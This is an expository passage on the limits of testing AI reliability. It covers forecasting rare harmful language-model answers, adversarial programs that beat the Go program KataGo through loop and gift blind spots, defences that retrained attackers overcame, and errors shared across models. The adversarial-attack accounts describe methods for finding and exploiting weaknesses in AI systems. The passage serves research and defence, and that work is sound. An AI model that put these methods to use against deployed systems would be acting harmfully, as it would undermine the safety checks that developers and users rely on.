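Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion missions without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. At one hour each, those missions would take about 340,000 years.

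Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. A program might be that reliable, but testing would not give its users adequate evidence of it.

Language models face a similar difficulty because a test may contain a thousand requests, while a widely used model handles billions a day. A model's answer to the same request can vary, so a request that produced a safe answer once may have a small probability of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured that probability for each request to get more information from each test case, and studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number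 of requests increases.

Suppose that among the test requests, the most dangerous 1 in 100 each have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will shrink by about the same fraction each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The next exponents would be 2.25 and about 1.69, so the worst request in 10,000 would have about a 0.6% probability of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer could predict this risk even if every answer in the test had been harmless.

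To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the requests instead of just the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

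A forecast that is off by a factor of ten, a large error for most purposes, may still be good enough to warn a developer that harmless test results will not last. Each forecast depends on only the ten highest values in the sample, so a few unusual requests can distort it. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, which developers cannot count on when real users write the requests. And they had to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand, so their method can predict that a known kind of failure will become common enough to matter, but it cannot reveal a kind nobody has thought to measure.

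### A superhuman Go program's blind spot

All of these estimates can fail badly when an opponent chooses the cases. The best example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go and learned mostly by playing against itself. In ordinary games it is far better than any human. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

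Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

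So they trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it exploited a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large group that formed a loop, then surrounded the loop and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate fell only one move before the capture.

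Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough. The amount of search is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions KataGo examines before each move. These are the results against KataGo without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

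KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and with 10 million it takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The adversary generally plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's trick by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online without help from a computer.

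KataGo's developer, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, wrote that people had noticed a few years earlier that programs of this type often misjudged large loops. The adversary was the first program to aim for such positions. Someone estimating the danger from ordinary games would have found it tiny, and would have been right about those games, but against the adversary the failure happened in nearly every game.

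### A partial explanation

Lightvector suggested, as an oversimplification, that the network judges a group by something like following it in every direction and counting the empty points beside it until it reaches the ends. A loop has no ends, so the network would keep going round and count the same points again. If it counted three empty points four times each, a group in serious danger would seem to have 12 and look safe. Lightvector thought this method would work on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

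Evidence from inside the network is consistent with this account. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a loop in one and broke it in the other. The network's activity was similar for both positions up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed strongly in the 26th. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same channels. These channels are probably involved in the mistake, but nobody has shown that they count anything.

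One suggested cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore learn a rule that works only locally. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players. A newly trained adversary still beat it with loops in 78% of games, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. The transformer could have learned a similar faulty way of counting.

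A network's design may still affect how bad the problem is. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 games from the original adversary, the attack's success rate was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But those games came from an attack on KataGo, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might do much better.

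### Repairs that new attacks overcame

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still using loops but in a slightly different way.

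Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The second was the vision transformer. All the results below are for adversaries trained or retrained after the defence was in place.

| Defence | New attack | Won by the adversary | KataGo's visits per move |
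|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loops, May 2023 version | Loop | 47% | 4,096 |
| More training on loops, December 2023 version | Loop | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same December 2023 version | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| Examples of both new attacks added, May 2024 version | Loop | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop | 81% | 512 |
| The same nine rounds, with the last round's adversary | Loop | 42% | 65,536 |
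| Vision transformer | Loop | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture, and KataGo loses a large part of the board. The network receives information about this rule, but its predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. The attack doesn't involve loops. Training the adversary that found it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

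The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Each version also learned to beat the previous round's attack in more than 95% of games. But protection against one kind of loop carried over poorly to others. Loops vary in size, the stones inside them can be arranged in many ways, and self-play seldom produces such loops.

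A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* said that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts and one or two bugs that more training could fix, or it might have so many errors that someone could always find another. The results up to 2024 count against the first possibility, at least for the training that developers had tried. They don't establish the second, because new attacks were becoming less effective against KataGo when it searched deeply.

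Newer versions of KataGo may be less vulnerable. Work on blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, and the KataGo training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. But stronger ordinary play is poor evidence that a weakness is gone, because KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with the program's creator, lists circular groups as still difficult for Go programs.

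People see the loop attacks as variations on one trick, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a beginner to defend against it. Sorted this way, the attacks are a single failure type that has occurred thousands of times, so they add nothing to the Good–Turing estimate. But KataGo needed separate training for different variants, so sorting them by which repair fixes them would give many types. People can therefore understand a failure well enough to avoid it themselves without knowing how to remove it from a system.

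KataGo is also a counterexample to the argument that a system is probably sound wherever the known causes of failure are absent. Someone could have studied the loops, checked that a board contained none, and still seen KataGo lose to the gift attack. Hospitals rarely face opponents who search for their models' weaknesses, so the argument may be safer for the cancer model. A bank's loan model is more exposed, because applicants who find a weakness can profit from it and tell others.

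The case also shows that a system can be better than people overall and still be wrong in a particular disagreement with one of them. An amateur who objected that KataGo's loop was in danger would have been right, even though KataGo judges almost every other position better than any amateur does.

### Errors that different models share

A second model could help people find failures they have not noticed in the first, since they can investigate every case on which the two disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

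*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

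Better models do not seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed substantially more often, as did models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models are more likely to choose them. In other cases the official answer may be wrong, as it often was when all of Guo's image classifiers failed on the same photograph.

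The loops in Go are a clearer case, because once a group is captured there is no doubt about who was right. An adversary trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it loses to human amateurs. People who learned its strategy have used it against both programs and at least two others. Anyone who had checked KataGo's judgement of a loop with another program could easily have got the same wrong answer.

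Shared blind spots also distort estimates of how many faults remain. One method, also used by ecologists to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two independent inspections. If one inspector finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different faults, so about five should remain. But if both inspectors tend to find the same faults and miss the same others, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two similar language models would therefore probably be a poor pair of inspectors. A person and a model might do better, since an amateur can see the danger in a loop that several superhuman programs miss.
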